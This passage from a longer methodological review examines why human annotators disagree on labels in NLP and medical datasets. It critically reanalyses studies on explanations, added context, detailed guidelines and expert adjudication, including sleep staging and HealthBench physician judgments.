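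Other annotators' judgments of a reason also match its writer's only loosely. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how much approval their reasons received from other annotators. Of the 100 lowest-ranked labels, 47 were errors in the judgment of the annotators who had assigned them, about three times the rate among all labels. At least one annotator still defended each of the other 53. Neutral labels caused particular trouble. Of the 153 neutral reasons that failed the writer's check, the other annotators' check or both, 92 failed only the other annotators' check.

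The reanalysis also examined which annotators approved of whose reasons. Some annotators were stricter than others, and some sentence pairs drew more rejections. Certain annotators also approved of certain colleagues' reasons more often than either person's general habits would predict. This could mean that some annotators share a way of reading that others don't, which would favour the plural-label view.

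*From Ground Truth to Measurement* treats this as evidence for plural truths, not proof, since two annotators might agree so often only because they share a bad shortcut or the same training. Some of the pattern may also come from annotators judging their own reasons, which people probably approve of more readily than other people's. The model covers 16 combinations of author and judge, which for four annotators must include each person judging herself.

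### Stable habits of reasoning

If surviving disagreements follow stable differences between raters, those differences should appear in the raters' reasons as well as their labels. Hong and colleagues looked for them by sorting the explanations from both inference datasets into eight categories, including reliance on the meaning of words, inference from background knowledge, and remarks that the premise doesn't mention something. The categories are fairly reliable, with kappas of 0.83 and 0.79 when a second person classified 100 explanations from each dataset.

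The annotators differed in how often they chose neutral and how often they relied on background knowledge. In the data of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, where all four annotators labelled the same 500 pairs, neutral made up 44% of one annotator's labels and 59% of another's. Inferences from background knowledge made up between 12% and 30% of each annotator's reasons. Among four of the most active annotators in the data of Jiang and colleagues, one relied on such inferences in 54% of her explanations and another in only 16%. An annotator who readily fills gaps with what she knows about the world will tend to find entailments and contradictions where a more literal reader finds neither. This disagreement is systematic, but it doesn't show which habit is better.

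Hong and colleagues also asked whether people differ more in their reasoning or in how they get from a reason to a label. Annotators who gave the same category of reason usually gave the same label, but those who gave the same label agreed less on the category of reason. Hong and colleagues conclude that most of the variation arises in the reasoning.

This is plausible, but some categories nearly determine the label. Someone who says that the premise doesn't mention something will normally choose neutral, so two people who say it tend to agree. The annotators who disagreed about the author's hunches were exceptions.

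It is also hard to tell how often annotators who choose different labels share the same reading. Hong and colleagues measured how similar the wording of the explanations was, on a scale where 100 means identical. In the data of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the average was 53 when all four annotators chose the same label and 48 when they used all three labels. Explanations of the same sentence pair repeat many of the same words whatever the reasoning, and a measure of this kind may detect little else, so the small gap is weak evidence that people who disagree over labels reason almost alike.

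### Disagreements in name only

Annotators who see one another's answers sometimes decide that they never disagreed. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators read Reddit comments, wrote down the main toxic implication of each, and then answered detailed questions about it, such as whom it targeted. They later reviewed their answers for 47 of the English comments with everyone's choices in view, correcting their errors and classifying the remaining differences.

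One commenter blamed President Erdogan for abandoning secularism and wondered whether an earthquake in Turkey was divine punishment. One annotator recorded the comment as implying that Muslim Turks had suffered harm, and another as implying that Erdogan had behaved badly. On review, they accepted that it implied both.

Such cases were common. The three annotators originally described the whole implication the same way for only 4% of the comments. Correcting errors raised this to 11%, and counting compatible answers as agreement raised it to 43%. For another 36%, the annotators still disagreed but accepted each other's readings as valid. The remaining 21% involved at least one difference that they could not explain in any of these ways, usually because one annotator thought another's interpretation was wrong.

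So errors accounted for little of the disagreement, and much of the rest came from asking for one main implication when a comment had several. But Schouten and colleagues examined only comments that the annotators already agreed had a toxic implication, so the results don't cover disputes over whether a comment was toxic at all. The annotators also classified their own disputes, partly by discussing them. They may sometimes have called a colleague's answer "also correct" to be polite or to end an argument, and no outsider checked how often this happened.

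### Turning explanations into scores

If people often see the same thing but use the labels differently, researchers might be able to correct for this afterwards. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt. Crowdworkers judged how completely an AI system or a human expert had answered questions about news articles. They graded each answer as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything, and explained the grade. In one case, workers disagreed about whether the missing information was minor or major, though several pointed to the same omission, that some sherpas might not return.

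Wadhwa and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to convert each grade and its explanation into a score from 0 to 100, given the article and a common scoring rubric. Agreement between workers did not improve. They measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people rank everything in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.33 before the conversion and 0.32 after.

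This does not show that workers used the grades in the same way. The method did not adjust the two extreme grades, which made up 85% of all grades. If one worker called an answer complete and another found a minor omission, the conversion could shrink the gap between their scores but never close it. Wadhwa and colleagues wanted the scores to preserve real differences of opinion.

They had more success translating individual explanations. Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the workers' judgments, and the model's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 for a fixed conversion from grade to score. The improvement came from minor omissions, where the error fell from 15.1 points to 7.9. For major omissions, the fixed conversion was closer (12.8 points against 14.4). The experts scored the workers' explanations, not the answers themselves, so the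 comparison can't show whether the workers had judged the answers correctly.

### One explanation for everyone

In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) gave all annotators the same explanation, written by a language model, whereas annotators who read several colleagues' reasons will often find conflicting arguments. Four annotators per task labelled 500 utterances from conversations. One task was to label the sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and the other was to decide whether the speaker was expressing an opinion.

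The annotators then reviewed their labels alongside the model's reasoning. The reasoning included examples of each label and a step-by-step analysis of the utterance, but not the label the model would have chosen. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava told annotators to revise a label only if the explanation revealed something they had overlooked or clarified a boundary between labels.

Average kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinion, although annotators revised only 0.74% of their sentiment labels and 1.05% of their opinion labels. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava conclude that the explanations settled a small number of ambiguous cases without causing widespread changes.

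It is surprising that so few revisions could raise kappa so much, and some arithmetic shows what it would take. Let d be the share of items on which two raters differ. The formula for kappa can then be written as

kappa = 1 − d / (1 − p_e)

where p_e is chance agreement, as before. If p_e stays roughly constant, a rise in kappa of Δ means that d has fallen by Δ × (1 − p_e). Revising one label can end at most one dispute between two raters. If each rater revises a share r of her labels, d can therefore fall by at most 2r, so

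Δ × (1 − p_e) ≤ 2r

For sentiment, Δ is 0.22 and 2r is 0.0148, so 1 − p_e is at most 0.067, which means chance agreement is at least 93%. The same limit applies to the average over all pairs of the four annotators.

Chance agreement can only be that high if nearly all the items share one label. If raters use each label about as often as one another, the most common sentiment must cover at least 96% of the utterances, which leaves fewer than 20 of the 500 for the other two sentiments combined. An average pair of raters would have disagreed on at most eight utterances at first and about one at the end, and nearly every revision would have had to resolve a disagreement. If the three sentiments were equally common, the same rise in kappa would require annotators to revise at least 7.3% of their labels, about ten times as many as they did.

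The data may be this lopsided, since a lot of everyday conversation is neutral. In that case, the rise to near-perfect agreement depends on a few utterances. If the data are more balanced, at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. The opinion result is easier to believe because it requires chance agreement of at least 82%, which would follow if about 90% of the utterances had the same label.

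Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava write that a substantial portion of the disputes ended, but give no number. If chance agreement stayed constant, the number of disputes changed in proportion to 1 − kappa, falling to about 8% of its original level for sentiment (0.02/0.24) and about 56% for opinion (0.15/0.27). These percentages are rough upper limits on the share of the original disputes that survived, since some of the final disputes may have been new.

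Even these figures don't isolate the effect of the explanations, because no group reviewed its labels without them. When two raters have only eight disputes, correcting a few slips on rereading could make a large difference.

There was also no ground truth, so the annotators may have converged on the model's mistakes. Withholding the model's label offers limited protection, because readers can guess that the model considers a remark negative if its analysis dwells on hints of complaint. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava argue that annotators weren't anchoring, or drifting towards the model's answer, because they revised labels in both directions. But a model that favours "positive" for some utterances and "negative" for others would also pull annotators in both directions. A better test would give some annotators an argument for one label and others an equally careful argument for its rival.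 If annotators agreed within each group but not across groups, their agreement would have come from reading the same argument, not from understanding the utterance better.

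## Adding context, evidence or clearer instructions

Discussion and explanations mostly draw on what annotators can already see or know. Researchers can also give them something new, either a fact about the item, such as the comment it replies to, or a rule about the category, such as an instruction to count mild insults as toxic. Both are information in a loose sense, but they resolve disagreements in different ways.

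*Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) gives an example of a comment whose meaning depends on the story it was posted under. A Fox News reader wrote "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa", misspelled Spanish for "no work, no beer". On its own, this could be a harmless joke. But the story was about states restoring work requirements for food stamps, and in that context the comment implies that Latino immigrants abuse the programme. An annotator who knows about the story can give a better answer to the same question.

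A ruling can settle a disagreement either way. Suppose two annotators read "you absolute muppet" and only one calls it toxic, though they agree about what it means and roughly how rude it is. Both would choose "toxic" if instructed to count mild insults as toxic, or "acceptable" if instructed to ignore them. By contrast, learning about the food stamp story makes the hateful reading more likely, and no equally true fact about where the comment appeared would make it less likely.

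Agreement after a ruling is poor evidence that the item had a single correct label all along, because the annotators may now be answering a different question. Even when a ruling only spells out what the guideline's writers always meant, an annotator who had misunderstood them learns about the project rather than the item.

### Labels that change with context

Context often changes the labels annotators choose. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowdworkers labelled 8,018 tweets with and without the preceding conversation. The share labelled abusive was 18% without the conversation and 10% with it. Ironic remarks, for instance, can look abusive to someone who hasn't seen the message they reply to. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) gives examples of shifts in both directions. One comment looked neutral alone but hateful beside the comment it replied to, while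 another looked hateful alone but was in fact opposing someone else's hate.

These shifts don't show that context ends disputes. If five annotators all call a tweet abusive when they see it alone, but split three to two when they see the conversation, the share of abusive labels falls and a new dispute appears. The agreement in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* doesn't show this either, because its researchers repeatedly discarded the annotators a statistical model rated least competent until the rest reached substantial agreement.

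### More ratings and more context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement about inference persists when researchers collect more ratings and when raters see more context. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first, instead of choosing a label. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

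Ratings for a pair of sentences should form a single hump if disagreement is only noise around one right answer. If people read the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two humps that reappear when new people rate it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both kinds of curve to some of the ratings and checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. Most pairs had one hump, but about 20% had a substantial second one. In one of these, raters disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it forcefully.

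To test the effect of context, researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and made a second version of each by replacing one word with a related word. They collected ratings of the two words alone, of the two sentences, and of the altered sentence preceded by a full paragraph. They also rescaled each rater's scores so that people who used more of the slider didn't seem to disagree more.

| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | Better prediction from allowing several humps |
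| --- | --- | --- |
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, disagreement grew with context. When raters saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking", they mostly agreed that one may or may not involve the other. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought a sentence about picnicking was false, while a smaller group stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that isolated words have conventional default readings, while a paragraph gives each reader more material for her own inferences.

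They called this result exploratory, partly because longer texts demand more effort. Tired raters should produce scattered ratings rather than distinct groups, so the last column is the better guide. Its value nearly doubled from words to sentences but barely changed from sentences to paragraphs. The step from sentences to paragraphs is the fairer test of added context, because going from words to sentences changes what raters are judging, from a relation between two meanings to a claim about a particular event. On this reading, adding the surrounding paragraph neither created new groups nor merged the existing ones.

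Rescaling could also have caused the rise in variance, because it gives every rater's scores the same total spread within a batch of items. If the paragraphs made the items more alike, for instance by moving more of them towards neutral, rescaling would magnify the remaining differences between raters.

Later work suggests that persistent disagreement is not always legitimate. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) examined sentences such as "she began the book", in which the reader has to supply a missing action, such as reading. It found similar disagreement among crowdworkers, although typically only one label was correct. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected explanations that suggest a mixture of error and legitimate variation. Their annotators withdrew about 15% of their labels on disputed sentence pairs, but most of the variation remained.

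### Separating doubt from disagreement

Two raters who score a comment 3 and 5 out of 10 may firmly disagree, or both may think that anything from 3 to 5 is reasonable. To tell these cases apart, Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve* has raters mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. The width of the range shows how unsure the rater is, and the average width for an item is called its ambiguity.

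They measure disagreement by how little the ranges overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, rater i's agreement with rater j is

agreement(i, j) = (length shared by both ranges) / (width of i's range) − (width of j's range)

The last term is the overlap expected if j had placed her range at random. Without it, raters would seem to agree more just because they were unsure and marked wide ranges. Chen and Zhang add up each rater's agreement with the others, average the totals, and reverse the sign to get the item's disagreement score.

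Suppose one rater accepts scores from 0.2 to 0.6 and another accepts 0.4 to 0.8. Half of each range lies inside the other, an overlap of 0.5, while chance would produce 0.4. Their agreement is therefore 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the disagreement score is −0.1. Because the score can be negative, a percentage fall in it doesn't translate directly into a share of disputes settled.

Crowdworkers rated 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity. Some saw only the items. Others also saw context, which was an example sentence for each word or the earlier comment being answered. A third set had no context but had extra guidelines, which other workers had written after discussing the items in twos and threes. One guideline was that statements about policies rather than people aren't toxic.

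Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. The guidelines produced the 22.2% and 11.2% falls in disagreement described earlier for the most disputed tenth. The people who gave these ratings hadn't taken part in the discussions, so the falls are evidence of what rulings written after a discussion can do, not of how discussion affects the people in it.

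A tenth of 50 items is only five, and about five workers rated each item in each condition. Some of the falls may also come from measuring extreme items a second time. New workers rated the same items in every condition, which allows a partial check. The guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and context didn't significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones. If measuring twice were the only cause of the falls, they should have appeared there too. But with so few items, a real fall could easily miss significance.

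The guidelines also made some raters less sure, significantly increasing ambiguity on the most disputed word pairs. Raters who learn that antonyms count as similar, and that a cause-and-effect relationship makes words more similar, have more to consider when they judge a pair. Across all 50 items in each task, Chen and Zhang found that the guidelines had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement, though both averages rose slightly.

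### How context can increase disagreement

When every item came with context, average ambiguity fell, but average disagreement rose by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. Neither rise met Chen and Zhang's strict threshold (p < 0.01), though the rise for comments came fairly close (p = 0.026). Both rises could be due to chance, but context could plausibly increase disagreement.

Added context can make people surer of views that already differed. If context halves the width of each range for the two raters above without moving its centre, they now accept 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Ambiguity has halved, but the ranges no longer overlap, and the disagreement score has risen from −0.1 to 0.2. Each rater has kept her best estimate but no longer accepts the other's.

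Context can also give raters something new to disagree about. Most people would find "look who's talking" fairly mild. If they learn that it answers an insult, one rater may excuse it as self-defence, while another may think the writer has joined a fight. Chen and Zhang suggest that context had a similar effect on the comments, clarifying the setting but perhaps exposing different ideas of toxicity.

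Sometimes the context is misleading. For the pair "bank, money", the example sentence described a man sitting on the bank of a river. The workers had probably been thinking of a financial bank, and ambiguity rose. Chen and Zhang regard this as a real increase in uncertainty that would be desirable in practice. That seems generous, since the sentence changed the item instead of adding information about it. They had chosen the sense of "bank" at random, although "money" already shows which one is relevant.

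### Missing information in medical judgments

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger dataset. HealthBench tests how well AI systems answer health questions. In the part they analysed, 186 physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion, and exactly two physicians judged nearly every case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

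For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately classified the uncertainty in the question put to the AI system:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disputed | Odds of dispute multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds are the number of disputed cases divided by the number of undisputed ones. The finding is a correlation between missing facts and disputes. It doesn't establish that missing facts cause disputes or that supplying them would end many, because nobody supplied any and the cases may differ in other ways. When a question lacks context, a good answer often asks for more details, and physicians may disagree about whether it asked for the right ones. Of the seven groups of cases in HealthBench, the one about seeking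 context had the most disagreement (30.0%). Filling in the missing details would remove the need to judge such requests, but it wouldn't settle the physicians' disagreement about them.

Medical uncertainty made no difference to the physicians' agreement, which is less surprising given that they were judging answers rather than choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer describes the evidence as mixed. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether doctors agree on uncertain medical questions.

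Borgohain and Mariathas report that the classification explains only about 3% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, which is compatible with a sizeable effect. If physicians had disputed the cases with missing information at the baseline rate of 13.2%, the number of disputes in the table would have fallen by 31%, from about 1,640 to about 1,130. Even this optimistic estimate, which assumes that the whole association is causal, leaves 69% of the disputes.

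They also divided up the variance in the labels themselves. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving a residual of 81.8%. They interpret this residual as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, plus passing inconsistency. But their model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes differences between good and bad answers that both physicians recognised. Two physicians judging the same case differed about 22% of the time, which implies a within-case variance of 0.11 (0.22/2), compared with a total variance of 0.18. By a rough calculation that sets aside the physicians' overall harshness, more than a quarter of the residual reflects differences between cases on which the physicians agreed.

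The 2.4% for physician identity means that few physicians were much harsher than others overall. It doesn't show that their disagreements were random. When Borgohain and Mariathas let physicians differ in how they applied each criterion, these differences accounted for half of the criterion's share, or roughly 8% of the variance, so some of the disagreement appears to be systematic. How much of the rest is stable is unknown, because no physician judged the same case twice.

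### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

The clearest evidence on instructions comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They gave 200 Twitter posts, each of which had split earlier annotators two to one, to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful. The second decided whether each post met a one-sentence definition of hate speech, which required it to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members. The third judged the posts against detailed criteria for hate speech and was asked to disregard any personal feelings about them.

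| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

(Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.)

With the short definition, two annotators disagreed on 27.5% of the posts on average. With the detailed criteria, they disagreed on 6.3%, a reduction of more than three-quarters. A definition alone was apparently not enough, since the group with the short definition agreed no more than the group giving opinions and disagreed on much the same posts. "Abusive" probably left as much room for judgment as "hateful". Some of the improvement may also come from the request to disregard personal feelings, which only the group with detailed criteria received.

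The reported agreement and kappa imply that the more common label made up about 80% of the answers in the opinion group and about 83% in the group with detailed criteria. The detailed criteria are therefore unlikely to have produced agreement by putting nearly every post under one label.

But these results are not evidence that anyone changed their mind about what is hateful, because the groups contained different people answering different questions. If Röttger and colleagues had also asked the third group for their personal opinions, those opinions might have varied as much as the first group's did.

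Röttger and colleagues would probably accept this, since they mainly argue that researchers should decide which question they want answered. They call instructions "descriptive" if they invite personal judgment and "prescriptive" if they suppress it. A researcher who studies beliefs needs descriptive labels, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. When annotators disagree under prescriptive instructions, someone has misapplied the guideline or the guideline needs work. When they disagree under descriptive instructions, they may hold different beliefs or one of them may have made a mistake, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

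Annotators can also work out rulings among themselves. The two annotators in *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* discussed the task and practised before they started, then reached a kappa of 0.98 on 648 comments. The researchers credited the discussion, which is plausible, but they had no untrained pair for comparison. Two people who settle on their own conventions may also agree with each other but not with a third person.

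### Very detailed definitions

If detailed criteria help, longer ones might help more. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tried longer criteria at the technology company Cisco. Their definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long and includes decision steps, exclusions and worked examples. They wrote similar documents for hate speech and nonviolent crime.

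Human annotators applied these definitions to 392 items from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems. When judging whether the user intended harm, three annotators were not unanimous on 2.3% of items for hate speech, 4.3% for harassment and 30.1% for nonviolent crime. Three language models given the same documents were not unanimous on 8.4% of items for nonviolent crime. On harassment, humans and models differed by about two items.

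Berlin and Swanda examined the cases where most humans disagreed with most models. Some annotators had filed an item under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without asking whether it also counted as nonviolent crime. Others had reacted to a death threat without checking whether it had an identifiable target, as the definition required. Berlin and Swanda conclude that people cannot keep definitions this long in mind. That may be right, but no human annotators worked from a shorter definition, so there is no way to tell whether the extra detail helped or hurt them.

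They did make this comparison for language models, using real conversations with ChatGPT. When GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 judged whether conversations contained harassing material, they disagreed on 47.2 per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition and 1.5 per 1,000 with the full document. Much of this fall came from the document's new rules, which put disputed conversations outside the category. For example, fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI system don't count as harassment.

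Across the three categories, the three strongest models still had 191 disagreements. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and judged most of it genuinely ambiguous. The models had typically cited different rules from the same document. For instance, one model might apply a rule about slurs while another applied an exclusion for educational discussion. Adding rules removes some disputes but creates new ways for rules to conflict. To settle these cases, a human reviewer had to rely on how suspicious she was of the user's motives, a judgement the document had tried and failed to standardise.

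### Disputes that remain after revision

Many projects test a guideline on a few items and revise it before the main round of labelling. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, did this for seven tasks. Ten professional annotators tried about 50 items from each task and asked questions. The researchers answered the questions and rewrote the unclear rules. Five annotators then labelled each of 1,500 items per task without seeing one another's answers.

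At least four of the five chose the same label on 44.8% to 89.9% of items, depending on the task. Ke and colleagues don't report agreement before the revision, so these figures don't show how much disagreement it removed. The task with the least agreement, sorting posts from a Chinese question-and-answer site into 15 classes, also had the longest guideline (about 27,500 characters), possibly because difficult tasks need longer guidelines.

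Ke and colleagues argue that the remaining disputes come from difficult items rather than unclear rules. Only about 1% of items had no leading answer, and they reason that unclear rules would have produced much more scatter. This is a weak test because one of the tasks had only two labels, so five annotators were bound to produce a majority. An unclear rule can also easily divide people into two camps.

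An example from Ke and colleagues looks like such a case. Annotators classified a payment to a business called Leisure Tea House. Three chose "Food & Dining" and two chose "Culture & Leisure". The guideline listed beverages under the first category and leisure venues under the second, and a tea house fits both. Ke and colleagues present this as inherent ambiguity, but adding a line to the guideline that assigned tea houses to either category would end the dispute. Because either assignment would work, the resulting agreement wouldn't show that the chosen category had been correct from the start. More information about the payment might also end the dispute. If the record had shown that the customer paid for a card table and not for tea, "Culture & Leisure" would have been the better answer under the existing guideline. But the annotators had only the name of the business.

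## Expert adjudication in medicine

Most of the annotators described so far were crowdworkers or students, so some of their disagreements may have persisted only because nobody involved knew enough to settle them. Medical raters have professional training and detailed written rules. The physicians in HealthBench still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases, but they made their judgments separately, so those figures don't show how much disagreement would remain after they considered each other's reasons.

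### Sleep staging

In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied technologists who score sleep recordings. A technologist divides a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone into 30-second windows and assigns each window to one of five stages: waking, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, or one of three depths of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3).

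The 36 technologists worked in 12 panels of three, and each panel scored one patient's night of sleep. Three patients were healthy, three had Parkinson's disease, three had Alzheimer's disease and three had sleep apnea. Thirty of the technologists held the same professional credential, and 23 had at least five years of experience.

Each technologist first scored the whole night's recording alone. The panel members then took turns reviewing the disputed windows, online and under pseudonyms. Each reviewer saw everyone's current label, chose a label again, and had to cite at least one of 36 rules adapted from a standard scoring manual. Reviewers also stated to what extent the recording showed the features the cited rule requires, such as a particular kind of brain wave. Later reviewers could read the reasons earlier ones had given. The review ended after three rounds, one per member, and a dispute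 counted as resolved only if all three labels matched.

The technologists initially disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%). After the review, they still disagreed on 1,667 of these (37%), which left 16% of all windows without an agreed label.

The panels started from unusually low agreement. Schaekermann and colleagues cite an average agreement of 82.6% between two technologists scoring independently. Their panels disputed 44% of windows, and two of the three pairs disagree when a panel splits two to one, so the average pair agreed on at most 71%. Illness made scoring harder, since panels disagreed more about the patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. The technologists may also have been in a hurry. The researchers paid each of them for an estimated three hours to score about 860 windows and then review up to 380 disputes. At about nine seconds per decision, many of the initial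 disputes could have been slips.

No panel reviewed its disputes without seeing votes or reasons, so the effect of doing so is unknown. By the formula given earlier, at most 25% of the disputes would have ended if panel members had changed their judgments independently and at equal rates. The panels resolved 63%. A review without votes or reasons could have resolved as many only if the lone dissenters were much more likely than their colleagues to change their judgments, which is possible if most dissents were slips.

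Some disputes must also have ended without any exchange of reasons. The first reviewer in each panel could see her colleagues' votes but not their reasons, because nobody had given any yet. If she was the lone dissenter and changed her label to match theirs, the dispute ended there. If she kept her label and a colleague later pointed out what she had missed, she had no second turn to change it. More rounds might have resolved more disputes.

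In an earlier, smaller study, *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three technologists discuss 30 disputed windows in person with no time limit. The technologists could declare a window irresolvable, but they reached agreement on all 30. If each dispute had a 37% chance of surviving, the probability of resolving all 30 would be about one in a million. This suggests that the survival rate isn't a fixed property of sleep recordings, although with only one panel it is hard to tell whether the format or the people made the difference.

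The agreement in person may have come partly from deference. One technologist's original labels agreed with the panel's final labels at about the level expected by chance (a kappa of 0.02), compared with kappas of 0.63 and 0.50 for the other two. Yet across the full set of 1,920 windows, she had matched the majority about as often as her colleagues. She may have been wrong about these 30 windows, or she may have given in to the others. Schaekermann and colleagues reported that discussions in person sometimes favoured the members who were most dominant or seemed most expert, so they hid identities in the online version.

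### Which sleep disputes lasted

To find out why some disputes outlasted the online review, Schaekermann and colleagues used logistic regression on the 4,543 disputed windows. These are the main results:

| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds of staying unresolved multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel mixes more and less experienced members | 0.58 (0.13) | 1.8 |
| Panel mixes members with and without the credential | −0.93 (0.16) | 0.39 |
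| Patient has Parkinson's, instead of being healthy | 0.91 (0.16) | 2.5 |
| Some members filter the signal and others don't | 0.83 (0.14) | 2.3 |
| Members view different numbers of signals | −0.44 (0.17) | 0.64 |
| Signal mixes many frequencies overall | −0.57 (0.11) | 0.57 |
| Signal changes a lot within the window | 0.54 (0.10) | 1.7 |
| Only some members cite slow brain waves | 5.12 (0.21) | 167 |
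| Only some members cite a major body movement | −2.88 (0.59) | 0.06 |

The results on training are much weaker than they look, because every window from a given night had the same panel and the same patient. Comparisons between kinds of panel therefore rest on 12 panels, not 4,543 windows. Only three panels scored patients with Parkinson's, so one stubborn panel could account for much of the Parkinson's result. Oddly, mixed experience was associated with lasting disputes and mixed credentials with resolution, but 12 panels are too few to make an explanation worth seeking.

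Display settings are better evidence because they could vary from window to window. Technologists choose which frequencies to filter out and how large to draw the waves, so two people with different settings see different pictures. In the in-person sessions, changing the settings sometimes ended a dispute without further argument. Online, reviewers could cite rules to each other but could not view a window with a colleague's settings. Some of the 1,667 surviving disputes may therefore have arisen because the technologists never saw the same picture, which fits the single-label view.

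Windows in which the signal keeps changing fit the plural-label view better. A sleeper may pass from one stage to another within 30 seconds, but the technologist must choose one stage for the whole window. Schaekermann and colleagues found that this was one of the two most common sources of in-person dispute, along with the scale at which people drew the waves. They suggest that parts of the brain can be in different stages at once, and that a transition can take minutes. A convention about which stage to record would end such disputes, but the sleeper's state would still be mixed. By contrast, windows with many frequencies throughout caused more disputes at first, but the panels resolved them more easily.

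Disputes over specific features had by far the largest effects. If only some members cited slow waves, for example, the odds of a lasting dispute were 167 times as high. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that such disputes explain lasting disagreement better than anything else they measured. But technologists had to cite rules that supported their labels, and the rules for different stages mention different features. Slow waves characterize N3, the deepest sleep stage. If one member ends at N3 and another at N2, they will naturally cite different features, so this factor partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict.

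Neighbouring windows also depend on each other. When the panel met in person, three of the 30 disputes needed no separate discussion once it had agreed on an earlier window nearby. The 1,667 surviving disputes may therefore come from far fewer separate disagreements, each affecting several consecutive windows.

The review also changed figures that doctors use. The share of sleep scored as REM fell, with changes ranging from a drop of 7.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. Over seven hours of sleep, 7.5 points is about half an hour. REM sleep declines in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, and its return can indicate that sleep apnea treatment is working, so a change of this size could matter to a patient. However, the evidence is not strong, because Schaekermann and colleagues tested three such measures and report a significant change (p < 0.05) only in REM share. The technologists trusted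 the revised scores more than their original ones, but there was no independent record of the true sleep stages to check the scores against.

### When a third party decides

The sleep panels could settle a dispute only by reaching agreement. In many medical projects, a third party chooses the label instead, and the original raters don't have to change their minds or even learn the outcome. The item ends up with one label even if the raters still disagree, so these projects can't show how often disagreement persists, but they can show what the disputes were about.

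*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt et al., 2026) tested AI systems against reference answers from doctors. Four oncologists read the hospital records of 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and answered 500 questions, such as whether a patient was currently taking a certain drug or was eligible for a certain therapy. Two oncologists worked separately on each question and could abstain if the records didn't support an answer. A senior haematologist reviewed their disagreements.

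The oncologists agreed directly on 326 answers (65%). The haematologist settled another 143, and Moll and colleagues excluded the remaining 31. Both oncologists had abstained on 29 of those 31, which is closer to agreement that the records gave no clear answer than to a surviving dispute. The haematologist declined to rule on the other two.

The haematologist also classified the 143 settled cases:

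| Classification | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interchangeable answers | 56 | 39.2% |
| Error or omission that would not affect a clinical decision | 52 | 36.4% |
| Different conclusions that would affect treatment | 12 | 8.4% |
| Ambiguous question or records | 10 | 7.0% |
| One oncologist had abstained | 8 | 5.6% |
| Both correct, but at different levels of detail | 5 | 3.5% |

In 61 of the cases, the two answers were equivalent or differed only in detail, so these were not real disagreements, like many of the disputes in *ToxiREX*. Another 52 involved minor mistakes. Only 12 disputes, about 2% of the 500 questions, would have changed how a doctor treated the patient.

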